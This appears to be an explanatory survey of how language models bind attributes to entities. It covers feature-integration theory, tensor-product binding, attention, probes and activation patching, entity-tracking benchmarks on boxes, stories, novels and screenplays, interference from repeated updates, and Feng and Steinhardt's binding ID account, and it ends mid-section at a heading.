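# How language models bind attributes to entities, and why binding failures matter

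## What does it mean to bind an attribute to an entity?

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of text to predict how a given text continues. To do this well, it has to keep track of who did what. Suppose a model reads "Ann paid the deposit and Ben signed the lease" and summarises it as "Ben paid the deposit and Ann signed the lease". The summary uses the same words as the original but is false, because it attributes each act to the wrong person. Binding is the representation of which act belongs to which person.

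A list of the words in a sentence doesn't show who did what. Both sentences contain the same words (Ann, Ben, paid, signed, deposit, lease), so a system that stored only the list could not tell them apart. The number of possible pairings grows quickly with the length of the list. If each person did a different thing, two people and two acts allow two pairings, while ten people and ten acts allow 3,628,800, all with the same list of words.

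*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines binding precisely for images. A "feature code" records which features occur somewhere in a scene, such as red or square, and an "object code" records which combinations occur, such as a red square. Anyone who knows the object code can work out the feature code, but not vice versa. In the paper's test images, each with 18 coloured shapes, the object code had 39.9 bits of uncertainty and the feature code had 7.0. A perfect list of the colours and shapes would therefore leave about 33 bits of uncertainty about how they combine, more than four fifths of the total.

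### Entities, attributes and the present text

An *entity* is a person, object, file or agent that appears in a text. An *attribute* is anything the text ascribes to an entity, such as a property, location, act, statement or promise. *Binding* means representing which attribute belongs to which entity in the current text. *Misbinding* means assigning an attribute from the text to the wrong entity. A *state update* is an event that changes an entity's attributes. For example, if Ann hands the lease to Ben, the lease has a new holder. *Entity tracking* means keeping each entity's current state correct as updates accumulate.

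Binding differs from general knowledge because it concerns only the present text. A model's *weights* are the numbers set in training, which stay fixed while the model processes text, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each text. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a text that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. The weights can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. But this Bob was not in the training data, so the link between him and Thailand must be in the activations. The weights do supply the general procedure for making such links.

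A single question can require both binding and general knowledge. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three boxes hold an apple, a banana and cherries, and the question asks for the colour of the fruit in the banana's box. A model that answers "red" may have the right colour for each fruit but the wrong box. Picking the wrong box would not explain the answer "blue", because none of the fruits is blue.

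### The classical binding problem

Psychologists first encountered this problem in vision. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system registers colours, orientations and other features separately and in parallel, and that focused attention on a location joins them into objects. Without this attention, features can recombine into "illusory conjunctions", such as when a person sees one shape in the colour of another.

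One of their experiments asked six people to search cards bearing up to 30 coloured letters. When a single feature marked out the target (any blue letter, or any S), each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds to the search. When the target was a combination of features, a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, each extra letter added about 60 milliseconds, as if people checked the letters one by one. Psychologists have since disputed how far attention explains illusory conjunctions, but the distinction between registering features and joining them has lasted.

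In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar observation to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they describe a network that represents "John loves Mary" by switching on units for John-as-agent, loving, and Mary-as-patient. If the network also represents "Bill hates Sally", six units are active, and the same six would be active if it represented "John loves Sally" and "Bill hates Mary". The units mark who is an agent and who is a patient, but nothing ties Mary to the loving rather than the hating.

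The network could have a separate unit for every complete combination, such as being the one who loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that it would then need almost as many units as the language has sentences. They conclude that a mind needs representations with parts and structure, and that a network with such representations would merely be the hardware for a symbol system. Their example shows that no flat list of features is enough, but it rules out networks only if they cannot represent structure in some other way.

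Smolensky (1990) offered one in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, part of work that began as a reply to them. He describes a structure as a set of *roles*, each with a *filler*. In the lease example, the roles are payer and signer, and the fillers are Ann and Ben. Each role and filler is a vector, a list of numbers. Smolensky binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid called the tensor product (written ⊗). He represents several bindings at once by adding their grids.

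Take Ann = (1, 0), Ben = (0, 1), payer = (1, 0) and signer = (0, 1). Simply adding the four vectors loses the pairing, and adding the tensor products keeps it:

| Text | Plain sum | Sum of tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| Ann paid, Ben signed | (2, 2) | top row (1, 0), bottom row (0, 1) |
| Ben paid, Ann signed | (2, 2) | top row (0, 1), bottom row (1, 0) |

Multiplying the grid by the payer vector shows who paid. The result is (1, 0), or Ann, for the true text and (0, 1), or Ben, for the swapped text.

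The scheme can also fail when role vectors overlap. If the signer vector is (0.6, 0.8), it partly resembles the payer vector. The grid for "Ann paid, Ben signed" then has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the payer vector gives (1, 0.6), which is Ann with a strong trace of Ben. A corrected cue, (1, −0.75), still recovers Ann exactly. Every role has such a cue as long as the role vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Three vectors of two numbers each cannot be linearly independent, so a third role would make some confusion unavoidable. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, a shorter account by Smolensky, describes this as graceful saturation, in which the bindings blur as their number approaches the number of role units, instead of hitting a fixed limit.

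In 2020, *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* still argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their direct experience because of the binding problem. Standard language models have no tensor-product component, so any binding they do must be learned in training, and researchers have to examine the models' internals to find it.

### How a transformer moves information

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The model gives each token a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running sum at each token is called the *residual stream*.

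*Attention* is the operation that carries information from one token to another. From the residual stream at each token, an attention head (one of many such units in a layer) computes three shorter vectors. The *query* encodes what the token is looking for, the *key* what the token can match, and the *value* what it will pass on. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Attention as Binding*, gives the standard formula:

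Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the dimension of each key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of query and key. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

Suppose a text ends "The person who paid was", and the query at the last token scores 4 against the key at "paid" and 1 against the key at "signed". If we ignore all other tokens, the softmax gives weights of about 95 and 5 per cent. If the value at "paid" contains information about Ann and the value at "signed" contains information about Ben, the last token receives mostly information about Ann and a little about Ben.

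An earlier layer could have copied information about Ann into the vector at "paid", because "Ann" comes before "paid". Information can't be copied the other way, because these models attend only to the current token and earlier ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* that in "Tim loves tea", nothing about tea can reach the token "Tim". A model could therefore combine the pair at the later token, give both tokens a shared marker such as the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt propose, or bind them in some other way.

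Dhayalkar reads this arrangement as a loose version of role and filler binding, in which keys act as roles, values act as fillers, and the residual stream is the sum that holds many bindings at once. If so, a model should confuse its variables when attention spreads over many tokens or when keys are similar, much as the two similar role vectors above mixed some of Ben into the answer. This is an interpretation of the architecture, so experiments are needed to show which of these things trained models do.

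### Probes and patches

Researchers examine activations with two main tools. One is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. For example, a probe might read who paid from the vector at the last token. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace many probing results to 2016 to 2019, and warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information.

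A probe can learn a good deal by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case from Voita and Titov in which accuracy differed only slightly between the two tasks, at 97.5 per cent on the real one and 91.9 per cent on the random one.

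A model may not use information even when its activations contain it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of candidate features and ranked them in two ways, by their weight in a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the researchers ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent, so the exact ratio deserves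 little trust, but the probe's weights were still a poor guide to which features drove the answers.

Huang and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of the binding information from a vision model's image-patch vectors, but they acknowledge that the model's later processing may be unable to access it.

To test use, researchers have to intervene. *Activation patching* replaces some activations in one run of a model with those from another run and records what happens to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it an interchange intervention and describe it as the standard tool for work on binding. Feng and Steinhardt's version runs as follows, with the second text filled in here for illustration:

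1. Run the model on a target text in which Alice goes with France and Bob with Thailand, and save the activations at every token.
2. Run it on a source text of the same form, in which Carol goes with Peru and Dan with Egypt, and save those too.
3. Restore the target run, but at the token "France" insert the activations from "Peru". Hold the activations at later tokens of the text fixed, so that the test concerns only what this one token stores.
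4. Ask where Alice lives and where Bob lives.

In LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, Feng and Steinhardt found that the transplanted country became the model's answer for Alice, while its answer for the second person did not change. So the activations at "France" carried the attribute, and the model used them. If neither answer had changed, these activations would have played no causal part in the task, and if both answers had matched the source text, they would have contained everything. The new country was still tied to Alice, which suggests that the model stores the tie in a form that does not depend on the country. The texts were short, templated lists of two pairs, so the result does not show what these activations do in longer prose.

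### Five kinds of error

Misbinding is one of several ways a model can misreport a text like this one: "Ann paid the deposit and Ben signed the lease. Ben said that the keys were in the drawer. Ann then moved the keys to the safe."

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misbinding | A real attribute goes to the wrong entity | "Ben paid the deposit." |
| Stale value | An earlier attribute appears as the current one | "The keys are in the drawer." |
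| Wrong source | A statement goes to someone who did not make it | "Ann said that the keys were in the drawer." |
| Omission | A needed fact is missing | Asked who did what about the flat, the model mentions only Ann's payment. |
| Invention | The attribute has no basis in the text | "Ben paid the agent's fee." |

A wrong source is strictly a kind of misbinding, in which the attribute is having said something. It has its own row because the statement itself can be accurate, and because the model is one of the possible sources. A stale value was once true of the entity it is attached to, so a reader can spot the mistake only by knowing the order of events. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is an error only if the reader's request called for the missing information.

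The table sorts outputs, but one output can have several causes. Psychologists who study visual memory have the same difficulty with "swap" errors, in which someone reports the colour of the wrong item. *People with higher autistic traits show stronger binding for color–shape associations* attributes these errors to a failure to retrieve the right item. A language model might write "Ben paid the deposit" because it stored the correct pairing but failed to retrieve it, because it never stored the pairing, or because it guessed between the names in the text. When an agent describes its own work, the error can also have causes unrelated to binding. Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model that has lost the pairing entirely will still name the right person about half the time if Ann and Ben are the only choices.

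## How accurately do models track entities in short and long texts?

A correct answer is evidence of entity tracking only if the model could not easily have reached it another way. In texts that describe changes, most things stay as they were at the start, so a model can score well by repeating the opening description and ignoring the changes.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a task that exposes this shortcut. Each text describes seven boxes holding up to three everyday objects each, followed by up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, take one out, or move objects between boxes. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains".

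Here is a smaller text of the same kind. Box 1 contains the key, Box 2 the cup, Box 3 the map, and Box 4 nothing. The table shows how three operations change the boxes:

| Operation | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | key | cup | map | empty |
| Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2 | empty | cup, key | map | empty |
| Put the coin into Box 3 | empty | cup, key | map, coin | empty |
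| Move the coin and the map from Box 3 to Box 4 | empty | cup, key | empty | map, coin |

An answer for Box 2 is correct only if it names exactly the cup and the key. A model that copied the opening description would name only the cup. Copying never works in this small text because every box changes. In the full task, each operation affects at most two of the seven boxes, and many boxes are still in their starting state when the question comes, so copying gives the right answer for those boxes.

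Kim and Schuster reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas to show how much such cases can inflate a score. In the experiment, a probe predicted the contents of seven beakers from a model's activations and got 75 to 76 per cent of them right. But 62.7 per cent of the beakers were still in their starting state. Many others were empty, which is clear from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" alone. These two easy kinds made up 87.6 per cent of all cases. The probe was right on 86.8 per cent of them and on only 3.1 per cent of the rest.

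For their own task, Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy by how many operations had affected the box in question. They compared each model with a baseline that randomly picks up to three of the objects mentioned together with the box in the text. Flan-T5, a small model from Google, and the original GPT-3 mostly repeated the opening description. Only text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat the baseline. After seven changes to the same box, it still listed the full contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases.

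The model was less accurate on texts with operations such as "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 4", which do not name the objects and so require the model to track what Box 3 holds at that point. Accuracy on these texts fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew.

### Does training on code help?

The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of computer code, whereas the GPT-3 models had trained mainly on ordinary text. Kim and Schuster suggested that this explained the difference. A program gives values to variables and later overwrites them, so a model can predict code better if it keeps track of the current values. However, OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained these models, and they may have differed in other ways.

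Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested whether training on code improves entity tracking by comparing open base models with versions of the same models further trained on code. On boxes that at least one operation had affected, the code versions clearly did better for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Google's Gemma. Further training on mathematics made little difference. For example, it raised one model's accuracy from 45.5 to 47.9 per cent.

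The best model in the study, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions, was right on 64.9 per cent of the boxes that had changed. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama was right on 97.9 per cent of unchanged boxes but only 4.3 per cent of changed ones, so its overall average of 28.7 per cent is misleading.

The code versions were also trained on far more data, up to two trillion extra tokens, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of code from that of more training. The question is now mostly historical, because developers routinely include code in training data and the models in both studies are several generations old.

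### Stories and human readers

Unlike the previous two studies, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) measured how well people do, in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They also replaced the boxes with short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Lila puts a postcard in a drawer, where she notices a letter. She moves the postcard to a box and then the letter to a bag. The question is where the letter is now.

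The stories came in five levels of complexity:

| Level | Objects and places |
|---|---|
| 1 | One object in one place |
| 2 | One object that moves between two places |
| 3 | Two objects, three places |
| 4 | Three objects with interleaved moves, three places |
| 5 | Four objects, four places |

The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers and tested them on only the first four levels because a pilot had shown that the fourth was already demanding. They tested the models on the fifth level too. Participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

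For explicit questions, people and models had to name the place themselves. For implicit questions, people chose between two options, and the researchers checked which of two continuations of the story a model rated as more probable. In one continuation, the character picked up the object from the right place, and in the other, from a wrong one.

People's accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent at level 1 to 65.0 per cent at level 4 on explicit questions, and from 89.0 to 76.0 per cent on implicit questions. These figures exclude participants who scored below 50 per cent on a task, so they slightly overstate people's accuracy. Accuracy did not reliably depend on how recently the story had mentioned the object, and Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that people struggled with the number of things to track, not the length of the story.

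Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, were close to perfect at every level. To find the model size at which the ability begins, the researchers tested Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. On implicit questions, where guessing gives 50 per cent, accuracy rose from 53.5 per cent for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 89.6 per cent for the largest (12 billion). Accuracy reached the human level at 410 million parameters. Replacing the objects with invented words or absurd objects, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not relying on where objects are usually found.

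A model of 410 million parameters is less than a tenth the size of any that had passed the boxes task without special training. The style of the text may partly explain the difference. The stories resemble the ordinary prose in a model's training data, whereas a list of numbered boxes and commands is closer to a program.

Drożdż and Heilbron also asked an easier question. They asked where one object was, while Kim and Schuster asked what one box contained. In the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last sentence to place the object always gives the answer, so a model could use that sentence without tracking anything else. No single sentence gives the contents of a box that has changed several times, because the answer combines the opening description with every later addition and removal.

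Scoring also widened the gap, because the boxes task required the exact set of objects, while an implicit question only required the model to prefer one continuation to another. In some of the printed examples, the wrong continuation names a container that has not appeared in the story, and a model could reject it for that reason alone. Small models did much worse on explicit questions. The instruction-trained versions of OLMo 2, another open family, scored 55.3 per cent at 1 billion parameters and 65.6 per cent at 13 billion, but 93.5 per cent at 32 billion.

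The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Small models track where things are well enough to prefer a correct sentence, but only much larger models can state the full contents of a container after several changes. The results on stories don't settle the question about code either, because the training data of Pythia and OLMo 2 included some code.

The claim that models exceed people needs a similar qualification, because the people were tested under time limits meant to capture ordinary reading. Kim and Schuster had argued that a transformer can attend to any earlier word while it answers, so the fair comparison is with a person who can reread the text. They reported no trouble solving their own task when they could reread.

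### When the same item changes many times

All these texts are short, and few things in them change more than a handful of times, but a patient's blood pressure or the status of an order may change hundreds of times in one record. Psychologists have long studied how such repeated changes affect human memory. They call it *proactive interference* when older values disrupt the recall of a newer one, and *retroactive interference* when the reverse happens.

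Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the standard test of proactive interference for language models. The model reads a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer". Each of the 46 categories receives between 3 and 400 values in turn, shuffled together with the values of the others. At the end, the model has to give the latest value in every category. It only has to find the last mention of each category, which requires no inference.

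Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values. Each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, whether from 4 values to 8 or from 200 to 400. The largest models started with perfect accuracy and were still fairly accurate at 400 values per category. Medium-sized models also started with perfect accuracy but, with one exception, fell to zero. How well a model held up was related to its number of parameters but not to the length of text it could accept.

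Accuracy also depended on the order of the stream. When Wang and Sun listed all the values of one category before starting the next, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a number of values that differed by model, then dropped suddenly to near zero.

Telling the model to forget the earlier values barely helped. With 100 values per category, it raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the remaining errors clustered around values that came just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values and an assistant gives made-up ones, followed by a new request and the rest of the stream. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values per category as it normally did at 30 to 45. But the break makes the model disregard everything before it, so it doesn't help when some of the earlier values are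 still current.

### Old values against new ones

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used nearly the same design to compare the two kinds of interference. They gave 39 models identical streams and asked for either the first value in each category or the latest. Average accuracy was about 94 per cent on both questions when each category had three values. With 300 values per category, it fell to 24.6 per cent for the first value and 3 per cent for the latest.

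Chattaraj and Raj also scored each model on each question by the area under its accuracy curve, which has a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values, so old values disrupted new ones more than the reverse. Human studies of this kind usually find the opposite, although Chattaraj and Raj tested no people. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the smallest gaps, scoring 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values.

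OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, had the largest gap, with 186.4 against 22.0. The 22.0 is somewhat suspect because it is almost exactly what a model would score if it answered perfectly at three values per category and got nothing right at ten or more. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, has the same score. Such an abrupt drop looks more like missing answers than growing interference, and Wang and Sun had found that reasoning models ran out of room for output on this kind of task. The overall direction of the result does not depend on these two models, but the claim that reasoning models are especially bad at finding the latest value might.

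Chattaraj and Raj sorted about 15,000 wrong answers by type, including some from 15 further models with incomplete data:

| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the text | 0.9% | 0.2% |
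| Nearly right | 1.8% | 0.7% |

When the question was about the latest value, more than half of the errors were stale values, which had been correct for that category earlier in the text. The models very rarely bound a value to the wrong category. A diagnostic check that only tests whether an attribute ever belonged to the right entity would therefore miss most of these errors.

Studies disagree about which old value a model tends to give. Chattaraj and Raj found that the wrong values came mostly from early in the list when there were few of them, and from all over the list when there were many. Wang and Sun found that the wrong values were close to the latest one at first, then further back as the number grew, and that a rising share were invented at the highest loads. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly changed a single item among unrelated lines and also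 found that models favoured the most recent of the old values. They attribute the difference from Chattaraj and Raj to a different test procedure. Until someone explains the difference in more detail, it would be unwise to assume that a stale answer comes from any particular part of a text.

According to Chattaraj and Raj, more than 97 per cent of models' wrong responses expressed no uncertainty. Models explicitly declined to answer in only 8.6 per cent of the cases where they gave no latest value, and never did so when they gave no first value. Stale values are harder for a reader to notice than missing ones because they look like any other answer.

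### What the newest models still get wrong

The strongest models can now track a single item whose value is overwritten many times. Guo and colleagues gave an item 256 old values and asked for the current one. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, returned an old value on 32 of 36 texts, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and a Gemini model were right on all 36. These texts had only one changing item, while Wang and Sun's had 46, so the result does not show that newer models would pass the larger test.

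For a harder test, the researchers then wrote logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release process, in which items move among 16 slots. One operation might move whatever is in slot 9 to slot 14, whatever is in slot 14 to slot 12, and so on. The log does not name the items as they move, so to identify what is in slot 14 now, a model has to track what was in slot 9 before, which depends on earlier operations. The difficulty is the same as in "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 4", but the text is far longer.

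GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, both after reasoning at length. Opus hit its output limit on nine of the questions. When the text instead listed what was in each slot at the end, both models answered all 40 correctly, so they could read a binding that was stated outright but often failed to work out the final bindings from the history.

Delayed effects may add to the difficulty. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly when operations in the logs took effect only once a later line confirmed them, and 16 of 17 when each line stated its effect immediately. With so few logs, that difference is only suggestive. Guo and colleagues also caution that these artificial logs do not show how often working agents make such errors.

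### Novels and screenplays

In stories written for human readers, characters' situations change in less regular ways, and the text often repeats or hints at what has changed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, built a test from 39 novels averaging about 150,000 tokens. They revealed each novel in pieces of 2,000 tokens and asked the same multiple-choice questions after every piece. The correct answer to each of the 870 questions changed 4.7 times on average over a book. People who knew the books checked the answers at each point.

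Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer 76.7 per cent of the time and the newer Gemini 3 Pro 75.5 per cent. The open models averaged 52.9 per cent. All of these scores are well above chance, which is 17 to 20 per cent with five or six options per question.

The researchers examined errors more closely on a second, artificial set of texts. When the correct answer had changed since the previous piece of text, models switched to the new correct answer 38.1 per cent of the time on average and kept an answer that was now wrong 21.1 per cent of the time. When the correct answer had not changed, they switched to a wrong answer 32.1 per cent of the time. Models therefore erred both by keeping outdated answers and by switching when nothing had changed. Some, such as GPT-OSS 120B, changed their answers too often, while others, such as Gemma 3, changed them too seldom. Some of the switching may be noise,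 because the researchers ran the models afresh at each point with a setting that adds randomness to the answers.

A multiple-choice score also doesn't show what kind of error a model would make without answer options. On an existing test of changing preferences, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with and without options, but outdated preferences made up 82.1 per cent of its errors without them and 29.4 per cent with them. Multiple-choice results on novels may therefore understate how often a model would report an outdated value in its own words.

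*STAGE* (2026) tests models on 151 full film screenplays in English and Chinese, each about 30,000 words long. At several points in a film, a model has to write down a character's current goals, knowledge, relationships, identity and constraints, rather than choose from a set of answers. In one version of the task, the model updates a correct description of the character from the previous point. In the other, it updates its own previous description, as an agent with a running summary would.

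The table shows how much of the character's current state each model's description covered, as a percentage:

| Model | Starting from a correct description | Starting from its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5 | 72.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.2 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1 | 29.4 |

Fewer than 1.5 per cent of the statements that GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini made about a character's current state contradicted the screenplay. The main failure was omission, which increased as models built on their own incomplete descriptions, especially for small models. Some omissions may be reasonable choices about what to include, because the score depends on a reference list of what mattered. Another language model did the grading and agreed with the consensus of human graders in about 90 per cent of a sample.

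The benchmark also includes questions that draw on several scenes, which models answered using a search tool. GPT-5.5 had the highest average accuracy, at 62.5 per cent. Even when the search had found every relevant scene, 27 to 30 per cent of answers were wrong, and on questions about the order and timing of events only 45 to 49 per cent were right. Models need to know when events happened to tell a current attribute from an outdated one.

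One concern with all these tests is that a model may remember a famous work's plot from training. *STAGE* includes a version of each screenplay with changed names, and the change made no reliable difference to how well models tracked characters. But a model could still recognize a film from a distinctive plot. The same kind of record is also useful for writing stories. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), a model updates one after each chapter it writes.

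### Length, entities or updates?

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven leading models on novels. The models had to summarise the plot, describe the setting and estimate how much time had passed in the story. None remained reliable beyond 64,000 tokens. But longer texts, including novels, usually mention more entities and describe more changes to them, so the result does not show that length itself caused the failures.

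Several of the experiments above included versions that vary one factor while holding another fixed:

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Old values of one item | Length of the text | Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect with no old values and got worse as they increased |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues | How often the correct answer changed | Length, at 128,000 tokens | Gemini 3 Pro fell from 70.3% on answers that changed least to 55.6% on those that changed most |
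| Wang and Sun | Categories in the text, from 1 to 46 | Updates per category | Accuracy fell steadily, but the text also got longer |
| Wang and Sun | Categories to report on, from 1 to 46 | The stream of updates | Llama 4 Maverick fell from nearly 100% with two categories to under 5% with 46 |

The evidence is strongest that the number of updates affects accuracy. Guo and colleagues replaced updates with unrelated lines to keep texts with and without old values the same length. On 320-line texts, GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters answered every question correctly when there were no updates, but made errors when there were 64 old values. Since the length was the same, the old values caused the errors. The result from Kim, Lee and colleagues suggests the same for much longer texts, but it is harder to interpret because questions whose answers changed often were also more likely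 to be of one type, which asked only for an item's current state.

Length itself can still reduce accuracy. A longer text gives a model more places to search, and models tend to retrieve facts less well from the middle of a text than from its ends. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models read more of a text, and that it fell much more in their artificial texts than in the novels. They suggest that novels often repeat the same facts, which gives a model another chance to pick them up. The number of updates also grew as the models read further, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

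The number of entities is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Adding categories to Wang and Sun's stream also made it longer. Their other experiment kept the stream the same, but reporting on 46 categories required a much longer answer than reporting on two. It therefore shows how much reporting on many entities at once hurts accuracy, but gives little evidence of the effect of merely having many in the text. Drożdż and Heilbron's more complex stories increased the number of objects, places and moves together.

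In the experiment with a fixed stream, Llama 4 Maverick could find the latest value in two categories almost every time, so it had access to the information it needed for all 46. Wang and Sun suggest asking a model to track fewer items at once. A user who needs the current state of 46 items might get better answers by asking many questions about a few items each than by asking one question about all of them.

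These scores don't show how a model carries out an update. When an object is removed from a box, for example, the model could erase the binding or only mark it as no longer valid. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how models handle such operations internally.

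## How do models mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

To explain why LLaMA-30B attached the transplanted country to Alice, Feng and Steinhardt propose that a paired entity and attribute share an abstract marker, which they call a *binding ID*.

### The binding ID account

Take the text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model handles it in four steps:

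1. It gives each pair a binding ID, k, that does not depend on the particular names or countries. Alice and France get k = 0, and Bob and Thailand get k = 1.
2. At the tokens "Alice" and "Bob", it stores the person together with the ID.
3. At the tokens "France" and "Thailand", it stores the country together with the ID.
4. When a question names Bob, it looks for the attribute with the same ID as Bob. It finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

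They propose that the model combines the content and the ID by simple addition:

Activations at an entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Activations at an attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) are vectors for the entity e and the attribute a, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the *binding vectors* for the ID k. The activations at "Alice" are f_E(Alice) + b_E(0), and those at "France" are f_A(France) + b_A(0). The two binding vectors for an ID can differ, as long as the model has learned to pair them.

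In the lease example, adding the vectors for Ann, Ben, payer and signer into one total lost the pairing. Addition preserves the pairing here because each token has its own total. The marker for k = 0 is present at "Alice" and "France" and absent from the other two tokens.

### Swapping and moving activations

If this account is right, the activations at each token contain only the content and the ID, so researchers should be able to replace an entity or an attribute separately. Feng and Steinhardt call this *factorizability*. They tested it by transplanting a country, and also by replacing the person and the country of a pair together. After the second change, LLaMA-30B gave the new country's capital when asked about the new person, but rated the possible answers about equally when asked about the original person, who no longer had a matching entry.

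The account also predicts *position independence*. If the model matches IDs, the tokens' positions in the text should not matter. This is easy to test in LLaMA models because they apply position information inside each attention computation and do not store it in the residual stream. Researchers can therefore change a token's apparent position without changing its activations.

Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two people until they had exchanged places, and did the same with the two countries. If position determined the pairs, the model should have swapped its answers. Moving the people had almost no effect. When the countries were moved, each became slightly more probable the later it appeared, whichever person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a general bias towards later text and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

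### Exchanging the binding vectors

A more direct test changes the ID and leaves the content alone. Binding vectors can't be observed individually, but the additive formula can be used to estimate the difference between two of them. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first country. The content of the countries averages out, which leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap their IDs.

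The table shows the ID that each token should have after each exchange, and how often the model still gave the answer that was correct in the original text:

| Exchange | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1% |
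| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 97% | 99% |

An accuracy of 0 to 3 per cent is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the model almost always gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of IDs made the pairs match again and restored the correct answers. Using random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97 per cent or more, so the effect did not come from just disturbing the activations.

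The altered bindings also affected further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, the question listed the favourite colour of the person living in each city and asked for one named person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65B was right 73 to 79 per cent of the time. Swapping one set of binding vectors lowered its accuracy to 24 to 28 per cent, and swapping both sets brought it back to 71 to 77 per cent.

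### Distance, transfer and scale

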